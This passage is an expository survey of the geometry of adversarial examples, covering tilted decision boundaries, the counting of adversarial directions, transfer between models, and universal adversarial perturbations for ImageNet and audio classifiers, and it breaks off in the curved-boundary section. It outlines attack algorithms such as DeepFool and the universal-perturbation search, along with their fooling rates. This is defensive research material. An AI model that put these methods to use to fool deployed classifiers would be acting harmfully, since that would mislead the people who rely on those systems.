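In a simple example, two classes lie on a horizontal line across a sheet of paper, one at −1 and the other at +1. A vertical boundary through 0 separates them, and both points are a distance of 1 from it. If the boundary rotates about 0 until it is only one degree away from the horizontal line, it still crosses the line at 0, so both points keep their labels, but each is now only $\sin 1° \approx 0.017$ from the boundary. A tiny step, up the page for one point and down for the other, is then enough to change the label.

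Real data vary a little in nearly every direction, so tilting the boundary reduces accuracy, but the reduction can be very small. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the surface and 0.001 across it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, while the typical distance to the boundary shrinks about sixfold.

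To find out why training would tilt a boundary, they trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages close fitting of the training data. They measured tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. The angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level and rose with weaker regularisation, as the classifier began to fit the quirks of individual training digits. In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An unregularised classifier fitted all of them and tilted by 87°. Its perturbations became barely visible, much like GoogLeNet's, even though it was still linear.

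The digit classifiers never tilted along directions in which the training digits do not vary, because overfitting requires some variation. They were vulnerable along directions that the data constrained only loosely. In the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, the vulnerability comes from random initial weights in directions in which the data do not vary.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, because tilts that result from fitting particular training images should differ between networks trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made that argument against explanations based on overfitting. Tilting may still explain why the boundary is close, but something other than overfitting would have to cause the tilt.

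### Counting adversarial directions

The linearity and tilt explanations for why the boundary is close both imply that an image has adversarial examples in many directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to count these directions. They looked for as many perturbations as possible that were at right angles to one another, each within a fixed L2 norm and able to fool the network on its own.

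The steepest direction is the gradient, and nothing at right angles to it makes any progress on a linear approximation. Their method therefore spreads the perturbations evenly around the gradient. Three edges of a cube meet at each corner, all at right angles, and each makes the same angle with the cube's long diagonal. If the diagonal points along the gradient, each edge advances $1/\sqrt{3}$ of its length in that direction. With $k$ perturbations in a higher-dimensional cube, each advances $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its length. If every perturbation must advance by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its length, the largest possible number is

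$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x J\|_2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the increase in loss needed to change the label and $\varepsilon$ is now the L2 limit. (The paper prints the fraction for $\alpha$ upside down.) When the right $\gamma$ was unknown, the team tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations.

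They ran the method on MNIST, limiting each perturbation to an L2 norm of 5. In each experiment they computed the perturbations on a source network and tested them on a target network with a different architecture. They also tested random mixtures of the perturbations, scaled to the same norm.

| Average result per digit | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fooled the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
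| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

The best evidence here against scattered pockets is that the mixtures also fool the network, which shows that the adversarial region includes the space between the chosen directions. If the boundary is nearly flat, the mixtures must mostly add the directions rather than subtract them, because reversing an adversarial perturbation moves the image away from the boundary. In that case, the region is more like a cone than a subspace in the strict sense.

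The paper's headline figure of about 25 dimensions comes from the fully connected pair and depends on the limit of 5 on perturbation length. If a flat boundary lies at a distance $D$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ that advances $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ towards it will cross only if $k \le (\varepsilon/D)^2$. With $D = 1.76$ and $\varepsilon = 5$, that allows eight directions, although the region beyond the boundary has all 784 dimensions. Doubling the limit would allow 32. The count therefore measures how far the permitted perturbation reaches beyond the boundary. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes the directions as a good indicator of the size of the adversarial space, though not a basis for it. They indicate its size only for a stated limit.

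A limit of 5 is also generous, at about 46 intensity levels per pixel. The average of 44 directions is well above the eight in the flat example, partly because a few very vulnerable digits had more than 200. The count also depends on the search method. A method confined to the piece of input space on which the network is exactly linear found, on average, only 2.58 directions for the fully connected source, of which 0.45 transferred.

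### How close the boundaries of different models are

Tramèr and colleagues explained transfer by measuring how far test inputs were from different models' boundaries along the same line. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, and a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum therefore usually crosses both. Adversarially training the second network increased the gap to 0.63, still far too small to stop a perturbation of norm 5. The models' boundaries were also close to each other along random lines and along lines towards digits of another class, with some exceptions when the source model was a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier.

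In another experiment, the team chose the perturbation without using a model. They moved every 3 towards the average 7 and every 7 towards the average 3, by an L2 distance of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. One fixed direction, with its sign set by the class, was enough to fool these models on many digits. This fits the idea that networks partly resemble a simple linear classifier, though the convolutional network resembled one much less.

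Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, however. The team altered two central pixels in every image to form a pattern that identified the digit perfectly but that no linear model could use. A quadratic model learned the pattern, but a linear model did not. Both remained easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. If two models rely on different features, their broad adversarial regions may not overlap.

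### Illustration: a half-space that noise cannot find

For the network with 200 units in each hidden layer, one set of adversarial MNIST digits had an average distortion of 0.063 per pixel, which is an L2 distance of $0.063 \times 28 \approx 1.76$. If the decision boundary were a flat plane at that distance, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to move a digit $1.76/0.1 = 17.6$ standard deviations straight towards the plane to cross it. The chance of that is less than one in $10^{68}$, so random sampling would almost never find the adversarial region, whether it was a tiny pocket or the whole half-space beyond the plane.

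The flat model matches the measured error rate of 0% at this noise level. At a standard deviation of 0.3, it predicts about two errors in a billion, but Szegedy and colleagues measured an error rate of 4.3%. Variation between digits could explain this gap only if many digits were much closer to the boundary than average. For example, a quarter of them would need to be about 0.3 away from it.

A slight bend in the boundary would also be enough. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an L2 norm of about 8.4, so it moves the image a long way parallel to the plane even though it hardly moves it towards the plane. Suppose the correct label fills a ball of radius 29 and the digit sits 1.76 inside its surface. Noise of 0.1 would still never push the digit out of the ball, but noise of 0.3 would do so about 4% of the time, which matches the measured rate. Noise of 1 would push it out every time,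 yet the network tested at that level still labelled 51% of the digits correctly. The real boundary must therefore be less regular than either a plane or the surface of a ball.

### Apparent stability in high dimensions

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, later proved a general version of the half-space result. Take an image at a distance $D$ from a flat boundary, and choose a random point in a ball of radius $R$ around the image, where $R$ is at least $D$. The probability that the point has the other label is at most

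$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{D^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For a fixed ratio of $D$ to $R$, this bound falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, the bound is about 1% for 784 dimensions and about one in ten million for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

They then extended the result from a single image to whole classes. In their simplest model, the points of each class are spread through a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are $2\varepsilon$ apart. Even when $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so that the centres are only 0.1 apart, a flat boundary halfway between them classifies almost every point correctly if there are enough dimensions. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, which puts almost every point on its own side of the boundary, at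 a distance of about $\varepsilon$. A perturbation slightly longer than $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary therefore changes the label of almost any point, while random noise rarely does. With 150,528 dimensions, even random perturbations fifty times as long as $\varepsilon$ would change the label of fewer than one point in a billion.

All points of a class are at almost the same distance from the boundary, so they also share adversarial perturbations. Sutton and colleagues proved that a perturbation that takes one point past the boundary by some fixed margin also changes the label of another point in the class, with probability approaching 1 as the dimension grows. Points can share perturbations in this way without any pockets or fine structure.

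The effect requires a gap between the data and the boundary. In a variant of the model, the classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Typical points then get closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise continues to change a steady share of labels. A small gap is enough to protect against random noise but not against an attacker.

For real networks, the team found the smallest adversarial perturbation it could for each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was two, five or ten times that perturbation's size. The table gives the results for test images. The noise columns show the percentage of attackable images whose label changed at least once in the 2,000 tries. Each CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST figure is a median over several two-class problems.

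| Data | Dimensions | Fooled by the attack | Noise, 2 times | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

The results broadly match the theory, since noise is least effective against the photographs, which have the most dimensions. But the flat-boundary bound is far too low. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times the attack size, it implies that at most one image in 5,000 should change label within 2,000 tries, but about 41% did. Part of the gap may be because the attack did not find the nearest boundary. If the true distance were about a third shorter, a flat boundary could explain the CIFAR-10 result. For the photographs, the boundary would have to be several times closer, so curvature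 is the more likely explanation there.

Training on noise is a poor defence for the same reason that testing with noise is a poor check. When Sutton and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 training images, the networks became much less accurate and hardly more resistant to attack. Goodfellow's team had found in 2014 that maxout networks trained with two kinds of random noise still mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits.

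### What remained of the pocket hypothesis by 2017

By 2017 little evidence supported the comparison with the rational numbers. Adversarial examples persisted along lines and in combinations of many directions, and the same examples worked against different models, which one would not expect of isolated points or tiny holes. Tramèr and colleagues rejected outright the picture of small, randomly scattered pockets.

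Three of the original observations still held: nearly every image the researchers tried had an adversarial example nearby, ordinary test sets seldom contained one, and random noise seldom produced one. "Low-probability" was still a fair description in the last two senses.

Tramèr and colleagues also repeated the claim that adversarial examples occupy a negligible fraction of the input space, citing the 2013 paper. That paper had not measured volume, and the claim doesn't follow from the noise results, as a half-space shows. Goodfellow's team had some evidence for nearly the reverse. They gave an MNIST maxout network 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above 50%. They concluded that such models behave sensibly only on a thin surface around the training data, so the region of reliable answers would be the small one. However, meaningless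 images are not adversarial examples, because they have no correct label.

The experiments also did not show that small pockets never occur. Goodfellow's team followed straight lines chosen from the gradient, and Tramèr's team arranged its directions around the gradient. Both methods find large regions behind a nearly flat boundary well, but would usually miss a small enclosed region elsewhere. Most of the direct evidence also came from MNIST, and even there the two convolutional networks shared only about two of the fifteen directions.

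## The discovery of universal perturbations, 2016 to 2017

Goodfellow's team predicted in 2014 that a perturbation made for one image should work on others. Most of the evidence about adversarial regions at the time came from handwritten digits, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for perturbations that worked across many photographs. They released their paper in 2016 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017. They attacked networks trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes.

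### Building one perturbation out of many

The team wanted a single vector $v$ whose norm is at most $\xi$ and which changes the label of a random image with probability at least $1-\delta$. Nobody can check this for every possible photograph, so the algorithm uses a sample of $m$ images and counts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+v) \ne f(x_i)\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the label of $x_i$ has changed and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through the sample one image at a time.

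1. Add the current $v$ to the image $x_i$. If the label has already changed, move on to the next image.
2. If it has not, find the smallest extra change that takes the image across a decision boundary:
$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i + v + r) \ne f(x_i).$$
3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$. If the result is larger than $\xi$, replace it with the nearest vector that is within the limit.

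After the last image, the algorithm computes the fooling rate on the sample. It stops if the rate has reached the target, and otherwise makes another pass.

The replacement in step 3 is a projection. Under an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole vector to length $\xi$ and keeps its direction. Under an L-infinity limit, it cuts back each number that exceeds $\xi$ and leaves the others unchanged.

Step 2 is the hard part, and for this the team used a method that three of its members had published a year earlier. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case. If $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is the difference between two labels' scores, the boundary is the flat surface where $g(x) = 0$, and the shortest way to it is a perpendicular step:

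$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

DeepFool approximates the network as linear near the current image, estimates the distance to the boundary of each other label, and steps to the nearest one. It repeats this until the label changes. Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, it then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. DeepFool may not find the smallest perturbation, but it comes much closer than the fast gradient sign method. On CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.27% of the image's L2 norm. The fast gradient sign method needed 3.5%, with a step just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

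A two-dimensional example illustrates the procedure. Three images are superimposed at the origin, and the L2 limit is 5. The first image changes label once $v$ moves it at least 3 to the right, the second once $v$ moves it at least 3 up, and the third once its movements right and up total at least 8.

The first image needs a step of 3 to the right, so $v = (3, 0)$. This does not fool the second image, which needs a step of 3 up, so $v$ becomes $(3, 3)$, with a length of 4.24. The third image needs the two movements to total 8. They total 6, and the shortest step that makes up the difference is $(1, 1)$. The result, $(4, 4)$, is too long at 5.66, so the projection shrinks it to $(3.54, 3.54)$. This still fools the first two images but not the third, because the movements total only 7.07. The fooling rate is two out of three, or 67%, so with a target of 60% the algorithm would stop here.

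If the second image instead changed label only when it moved at least 3 units to the left, its step would undo the first image's step, and no single vector could change both labels. The algorithm can always add up perturbations, but the sum is useful only if the boundaries around different images lie in compatible directions.

The algorithm does not look for the smallest universal perturbation, and a step that fools the network on one image can restore the correct label of another. *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) uses a version for sound recordings that keeps a step only if it raises the fooling rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original is also slow because it handles one image at a time. Later methods adjust $v$ directly by gradient, using batches of images. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the best fooling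 rate for VGG-16, one of the networks in the 2016 tests, is 97.4%, compared with 78.3% for the original algorithm. The 2016 results therefore understate how easy these networks were to fool.

### Results on ImageNet

The team computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 unseen images of the ImageNet validation set. With an L-infinity limit of 10 intensity levels, the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. With an L2 limit of 2,000, they ranged from 82.0% for GoogLeNet to 90.3% for VGG-16. The rates on the training images and the unseen images differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the perturbations were not just fitted to the training images. The paper also shows perturbed mobile phone photos that GoogLeNet mislabels.

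CaffeNet misclassifies 42.6% of validation images without any perturbation, and its fooling rate is measured over all images, including these. The perturbation changed 93.3% of its labels. Even if all the unchanged labels were correct, these figures imply that CaffeNet got at least 88% of the images it had originally classified correctly wrong once they were perturbed.

A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used a different method, which looks for the input direction that one of the network's layers magnifies most. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, this method reached a fooling rate of over 60% using 64 images.

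A universal perturbation's fooling rate can vary widely between classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) used another attack on VGG-16 with an average fooling rate of 46%. The rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37.

Moosavi-Dezfooli's team then tried each perturbation on the other networks. Each row below shows the fooling rates of the perturbation computed for one network, under the L-infinity limit of 10. The perturbations that transferred best come first.

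| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
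| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled every other network on at least 53% of images, and no perturbation had a fooling rate below 39% on any network. Transfer was strongest within two pairs of similar networks: VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, and VGG-F and CaffeNet, which are both shallow. The perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 had the lowest fooling rates on their own networks but transferred best, averaging about 62% and 61% on the other five. GoogLeNet's transferred worst, averaging about 43%. The paper does not explain the difference.

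A network also has more than one universal perturbation. The team shuffled the sample into five orders and got five perturbations for GoogLeNet that look alike in texture but point in quite different directions. The normalised inner product of any two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.1. On their conference poster, the team wrote that further training on perturbed images helped so little because of this diversity.

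### Dominant labels

The same poster shows photographs of a balloon, a joystick, a flagpole and face powder. The network labels two of them as Labradors and two as Chihuahuas once the universal perturbation is added. The algorithm does not target dogs or any other particular label, because each step goes to the nearest boundary.

To see how common this was, the team drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node for each class. An arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ means that most images of class $i$ receive the label $j$ when the perturbation is added. The graph fell into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows led to a single label, which the team called a dominant label. One cluster contained pillows, microwaves, wardrobes, window shades and other household objects. Another mixed great grey owls, leopards and platypuses with digital clocks and space shuttles.

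"Universal adversarial perturbations" hypothesizes that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space, which would make them easy to reach from most images, but it does not measure those regions.

Vadillo and colleagues tested it on a small network that sorts one-second sound clips into twelve classes: ten spoken commands, "unknown" and "silence". They computed ten universal perturbations, and "left" or "unknown" was dominant in nearly every case. They then drew a million random inputs from the whole input space, and the network classified every one as "silence", which was never dominant. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the other eleven classes, including the dominant ones, together fill no more than about three millionths of the space (arithmetic).

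The result comes from one audio network and may not hold for ImageNet classifiers. It also measures a region's share of the whole input space, nearly all of which is loud static far from any recording. A small perturbation can only reach inputs near the data, where a region can be extensive even if its share of the whole space is tiny.

Other experiments connect dominance to the label that the network assigns to the perturbation itself. As Vadillo's team ran the algorithm, the fooling rate rose along with the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to the dominant class, with an average correlation of 0.79. The team then searched, without using the recordings, for small perturbations that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class. These also worked as universal perturbations. Those made to be classified as "left" and "unknown" had average fooling rates of 32.6%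 and 30.3%, and those for the other classes averaged between 16.9% and 25.5%, compared with 37.9% for the universal perturbations from the original search.

Image classifiers show the same pattern. *FG-UAP* (2022), which describes a later attack, found that the most common label after perturbation was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) found that a network's response to a perturbed photograph correlated strongly with its response to the perturbation alone, which looks like faint noise to a person, and only weakly with its response to the original photograph. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) also reports that networks settle on a label at earlier layers when the perturbation is present.

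The dominant label depends partly on the search. When Vadillo and colleagues barred the algorithm from stepping towards "left", "unknown" became dominant in nine out of ten runs. When they barred steps towards both labels, "up", "right" and "go" became dominant. The average fooling rate fell only from 37.9% to 33.8%, so the attack did not depend on one exceptional region. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) likewise treats the dominant label as a target that the optimisation arrives at by itself.

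These findings may be compatible with a weaker version of the large-region hypothesis. If adding $v$ to almost any photograph raises one label's score, that label's region extends far in the direction of $v$ and lies next to a large part of the data, but it need not fill much of the input space.

### Unrelated boundaries would need a far larger perturbation

The most important argument in the 2016 paper concerns the size of the perturbation. For each image $x$, let $D(x)$ be the distance to the nearest boundary and $n(x)$ the normal, a vector of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. If the boundary is flat, $v$ takes the image across it when

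$$v \cdot n(x) \ge D(x).$$

If the normals to the decision boundary near different images are unrelated, any fixed $v$ works no better than random noise on a new image, and it needs a length of around $\sqrt{d}\,D(x)$ to have a reasonable chance of crossing the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had shown in *Robustness of classifiers* that this rule for noise also holds for boundaries that curve gently enough. They proved a more general version, in which an attacker may choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. That perturbation has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the distance to the boundary. For VGG-19 with $m$ equal to one hundredth of $d$, the formula predicts a factor of 10, and the measured factor was on average only 4% higher.

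Moosavi-Dezfooli's team estimated $\sqrt{d}\,D(x)$, the norm that random noise would need to fool the network, at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Their universal perturbations had a norm of 2,000, a tenth of that. The estimate is rough and may be low. DeepFool's average perturbation for CaffeNet is 0.27% of the image's norm, which for a typical norm of 50,000 gives a distance $D(x)$ of 135 instead of 52. Multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$ then gives a noise norm of about 52,000. This higher figure widens the gap, so the argument still holds.

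Fooling the network on a small sample of images doesn't show that their decision boundaries have anything in common, because the input space has so many dimensions that a vector can point partly along many unrelated normals at once. If 500 images have normals at right angles to one another, a vector of norm 2,000 spread evenly over them moves each image $2000/\sqrt{500} \approx 89$ toward its boundary, enough to cross one 52 away. The same vector would move a new image only about 5 toward its boundary. The fooling rate of over 30% on the validation set, using a perturbation computed from 500 images, is therefore good evidence that the boundaries have something in common. With 10,000 unrelated normals, the vector would move each image only 20 toward its boundary, and the algorithm could not have reached a high fooling rate even on its own sample.

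One version of the argument doesn't require flat boundaries. Random vectors of norm 2,000 changed CaffeNet's label on about 10% of images. If the directions that fool the network on one image gave no information about the directions that fool it on another, every fixed vector of that norm would fool it on about 10% of new images. The universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

The team also tried four obvious alternatives, all scaled to the same norm: adversarial perturbations computed for a single image by DeepFool and by the fast gradient sign method, the sum of all the single-image perturbations, and the average ImageNet picture. These and random noise had fooling rates between 2% and 45%, according to the poster. Some alternatives therefore did far better than noise, as Goodfellow's team would have expected, but searching for a shared direction produced a fooling rate roughly twice that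 of the best alternative.

### What the singular values show

To look at the shared geometry more directly, the team used DeepFool to compute a normal for every image in the validation set. They placed these unit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix

$$N = \big[\,n(x_1)\;\; n(x_2)\;\; \dots\;\; n(x_n)\,\big]$$

and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns concentrate in a few directions. The first singular vector is the direction $u$ that best matches the normals as a group, in the sense that it maximises

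$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(u \cdot n(x_i)\big)^2.$$

The first singular value is the square root of this maximum. The second singular vector is the best match among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Every column has length 1, so the squares of the singular values add up to $n$, and each square is the part of that total that lies along its direction.

For comparison, a linear classifier with two labels has one flat boundary, so all its normals lie along one line and the first singular value accounts for the whole total. At the other extreme, random unit vectors have no preferred directions. For 50,000 of them in about 150,000 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that all the singular values lie between roughly 0.4 and 1.6, so the top 100 directions together hold only about half a percent of the total (arithmetic).

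CaffeNet's singular values fell off quickly, unlike those of random vectors, so the team concluded that most of the normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. To check that this subspace matters for fooling the network, they picked a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that had not been used to compute the subspace.

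| Perturbation of L2 norm 2,000 | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random vector from the whole input space | 10% |
| Random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for the subspace. If an image's normal lay entirely inside the 100 dimensions, a random vector in the subspace would move the image about $2000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ towards or away from the boundary, compared with 5 for a random vector in the whole space. It would cross a flat boundary 52 away about 40% of the time, and one 135 away about 25% of the time. The measured 38% is in this range, though some of the agreement must be luck, since real normals lie only partly in the subspace and distances vary between images.

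The subspace also helps to explain why the five perturbations for GoogLeNet could be so different. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a normalised inner product of about 0.1 in size, compared with about 0.003 in the whole input space. Perturbations can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still come from the same small subspace.

However, the singular values cannot explain the 85%. They show that the normals share certain lines, but not whether they point the same way along them, because reversing the sign of any column of $N$ leaves the singular values unchanged. The sign matters because a vector that moves an image towards a flat boundary moves it away when reversed. If each image had only one flat boundary nearby, random vectors in the subspace could fool the network on no more than 50% of images on average. The universal perturbation does much better, so either most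 normals agree in sign along its direction or images have boundaries on more than one side. The same group addressed the question in 2017 with a theory based on the curvature of the boundaries.

Quickly falling singular values are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the fall alone may reflect how the data are represented more than it reflects the boundaries. Vadillo and colleagues repeated the analysis for sound, on the raw waveform and on the compact frequency features their network uses. In the raw waveform, the singular values of adversarial perturbations fell no faster than those of random ones. In the frequency features they fell quickly, but so did those of random noise added to the waveform, apparently because the conversion to these features concentrates any change in a few directions.

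Testing vectors from the subspace on the network is more informative, and the audio results agree with those for photographs. Random vectors drawn from the top 100 singular directions of the adversarial perturbations had an average fooling rate of about 48%, compared with 17% when the directions were derived from random noise. Using the top 500 adversarial directions lowered the rate to 18%, so few of the directions were useful. When used singly as perturbations, most of the top 50 made the network classify inputs mainly as "left" or "unknown", the two dominant labels. This suggests that dominant labels and the shared subspace have the same origin.

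### What this does to the idea of pockets

Adding a universal perturbation shifts the whole data distribution by a single vector. If the fooling rate is 85%, then 85% of the shifted distribution lies in regions where the network gives a different label than before. Neither the comparison with the rational numbers nor small holes scattered independently around each image can explain this.

The subspace experiment indicates that the regions behind these boundaries extend across many directions, as Tramèr's team found in 2017 for MNIST digits. Random vectors in the 100-dimensional subspace vary enormously, yet an average one fooled the network on 38% of photographs. This makes it very unlikely that each photograph has only a tiny hole beside it, at the same distance and in the same direction as all the others.

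"Low-probability" is still accurate in one sense, because cameras don't produce photographs with universal perturbations added. Such inputs are rare in the data even where the regions containing them are large and line up across thousands of images. How rarely noise reaches these regions is a matter of degree, since noise of norm 2,000 already changes one CaffeNet label in ten. The share of the input space that the regions fill is unknown for photographs, and the audio experiment suggests that how easily a perturbation reaches them is a poor guide to it.

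The 2016 results also do not rule out small pockets close to individual images. A norm of 2,000 is 15 to 40 times the distance from an image to the nearest boundary, depending on the estimate, so universal perturbations mostly test regions well away from the image. Under the L-infinity limit, between 6% and 22% of the validation images also kept their original label, depending on the network, and the paper does not examine the boundaries around those images.

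## Why one direction fools most images, the geometry worked out from 2017

A random vector from CaffeNet's shared subspace fooled the network on 38% of photographs, but the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) tried to explain the difference with two models of the decision boundary, one flat and one curved.

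### The flat model

Both models start from $r(x)$, the smallest perturbation that changes the label of image $x$. This perturbation points along the normal to the boundary. The flat model treats the boundary near each image as a plane, as the 2016 argument did. To simplify the mathematics, the distance to the boundary is set to 1 for every image, so the norms in the theorems are multiples of that distance.

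The theorem for this model assumes that the normals of almost all images lie nearly inside one subspace $S$ with $m$ dimensions. If $P_S$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $S$, the condition is $\|P_S\, r(x)\|_2 \ge 1 - \tau$ for some small $\tau$. There is then a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\tau)}$$

such that, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of images, either adding $v$ or subtracting it changes the label. (Here $e$ is 2.718.)

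The proof uses a random vector $v$ from $S$. For any one image, a random vector of this length moves the image far enough along the normal, in one direction or the other, with probability at least $1-\delta$. On average, a random vector therefore works on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images, so at least one vector in $S$ must work on that many, though the proof doesn't identify which one.

The norm in the theorem grows with $\sqrt{m}$, while the norm that random noise needs grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear classifier with $k$ labels, the normals are differences between the labels' weight vectors, so they span at most $k-1$ dimensions. Every linear classifier with far fewer labels than input numbers therefore has such a direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals of deep networks usually spread over more dimensions than there are labels. The bound is then too large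 to explain perturbations as small as those they had found.

### Illustration: the flat model with CaffeNet's numbers

The earlier estimate of 40% for random vectors from the 100-dimensional subspace that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested in 2016 comes from this model. It is only an illustration, because it places every photograph at the same distance from a single flat boundary and every normal entirely inside the subspace. With a typical component of 200 along the normal and a boundary 52 away, the chance of crossing is

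$$\mathbb{P}\left(Z \ge \tfrac{52}{200}\right) \approx 0.40,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

The agreement with the measured 38% is weaker evidence than it looks. The typical component, 200, is so much larger than the distance to the boundary, 52, that the predicted crossing rate has to be somewhat below one half. A distance of 20 would give 46%, and a distance of 100 would still give 31%. The simplifications also partly offset one another. If only half of each normal's squared length lay in the subspace, the typical component would fall to 141 and the crossing rate to 36%, but a second boundary near some of the images would raise the rate again.

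At a norm of 2,000, the theorem guarantees that $v$ or $-v$ fools 57% of images, while the direct calculation gives 80%. A guarantee of 85% requires a norm of about 5,700.

### Why this model stops at 50%

Under the flat theorem, an image counts as fooled if either $v$ or $-v$ changes its label, but a universal perturbation must use the same sign for every image. In a linear classifier with two equally common labels, a vector that pushes one class over the boundary pushes the other class further from it, so no single vector can change more than half of the labels.

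The same limit applies, however long $v$ is, to a network in which each image has one flat boundary nearby and each normal is equally likely to point either way along its line.

A fooling rate of 85% therefore requires either normals that mostly agree in sign or boundaries on both sides of an image. The normals don't have to agree closely. A vector of norm 2,000 reaches a boundary 52 away if only $52/2000 = 2.6\%$ of its length points along the normal, so the vector and the normal can be 88.5° apart. Agreement in sign probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Normals that agree in sign add up, so the sum of the single-image perturbations should work well too, but in 2016 that sum, scaled to the same norm, fooled CaffeNet on at most 45% of images. The comparison is rough, because images far from a boundary contribute more to the sum.

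A boundary that bends around the image would let $v$ and $-v$ both cross it, whichever way the normal points.

### The curved model

The boundary's bend in a direction $v$ is the curvature of the curve where the boundary meets the plane containing $v$ and the normal $r(x)$. The curvature at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there, so a straight line has curvature zero and a tight bend has a large curvature. The 2017 paper counts curvature as positive when the boundary bends towards the image and negative when it bends away.

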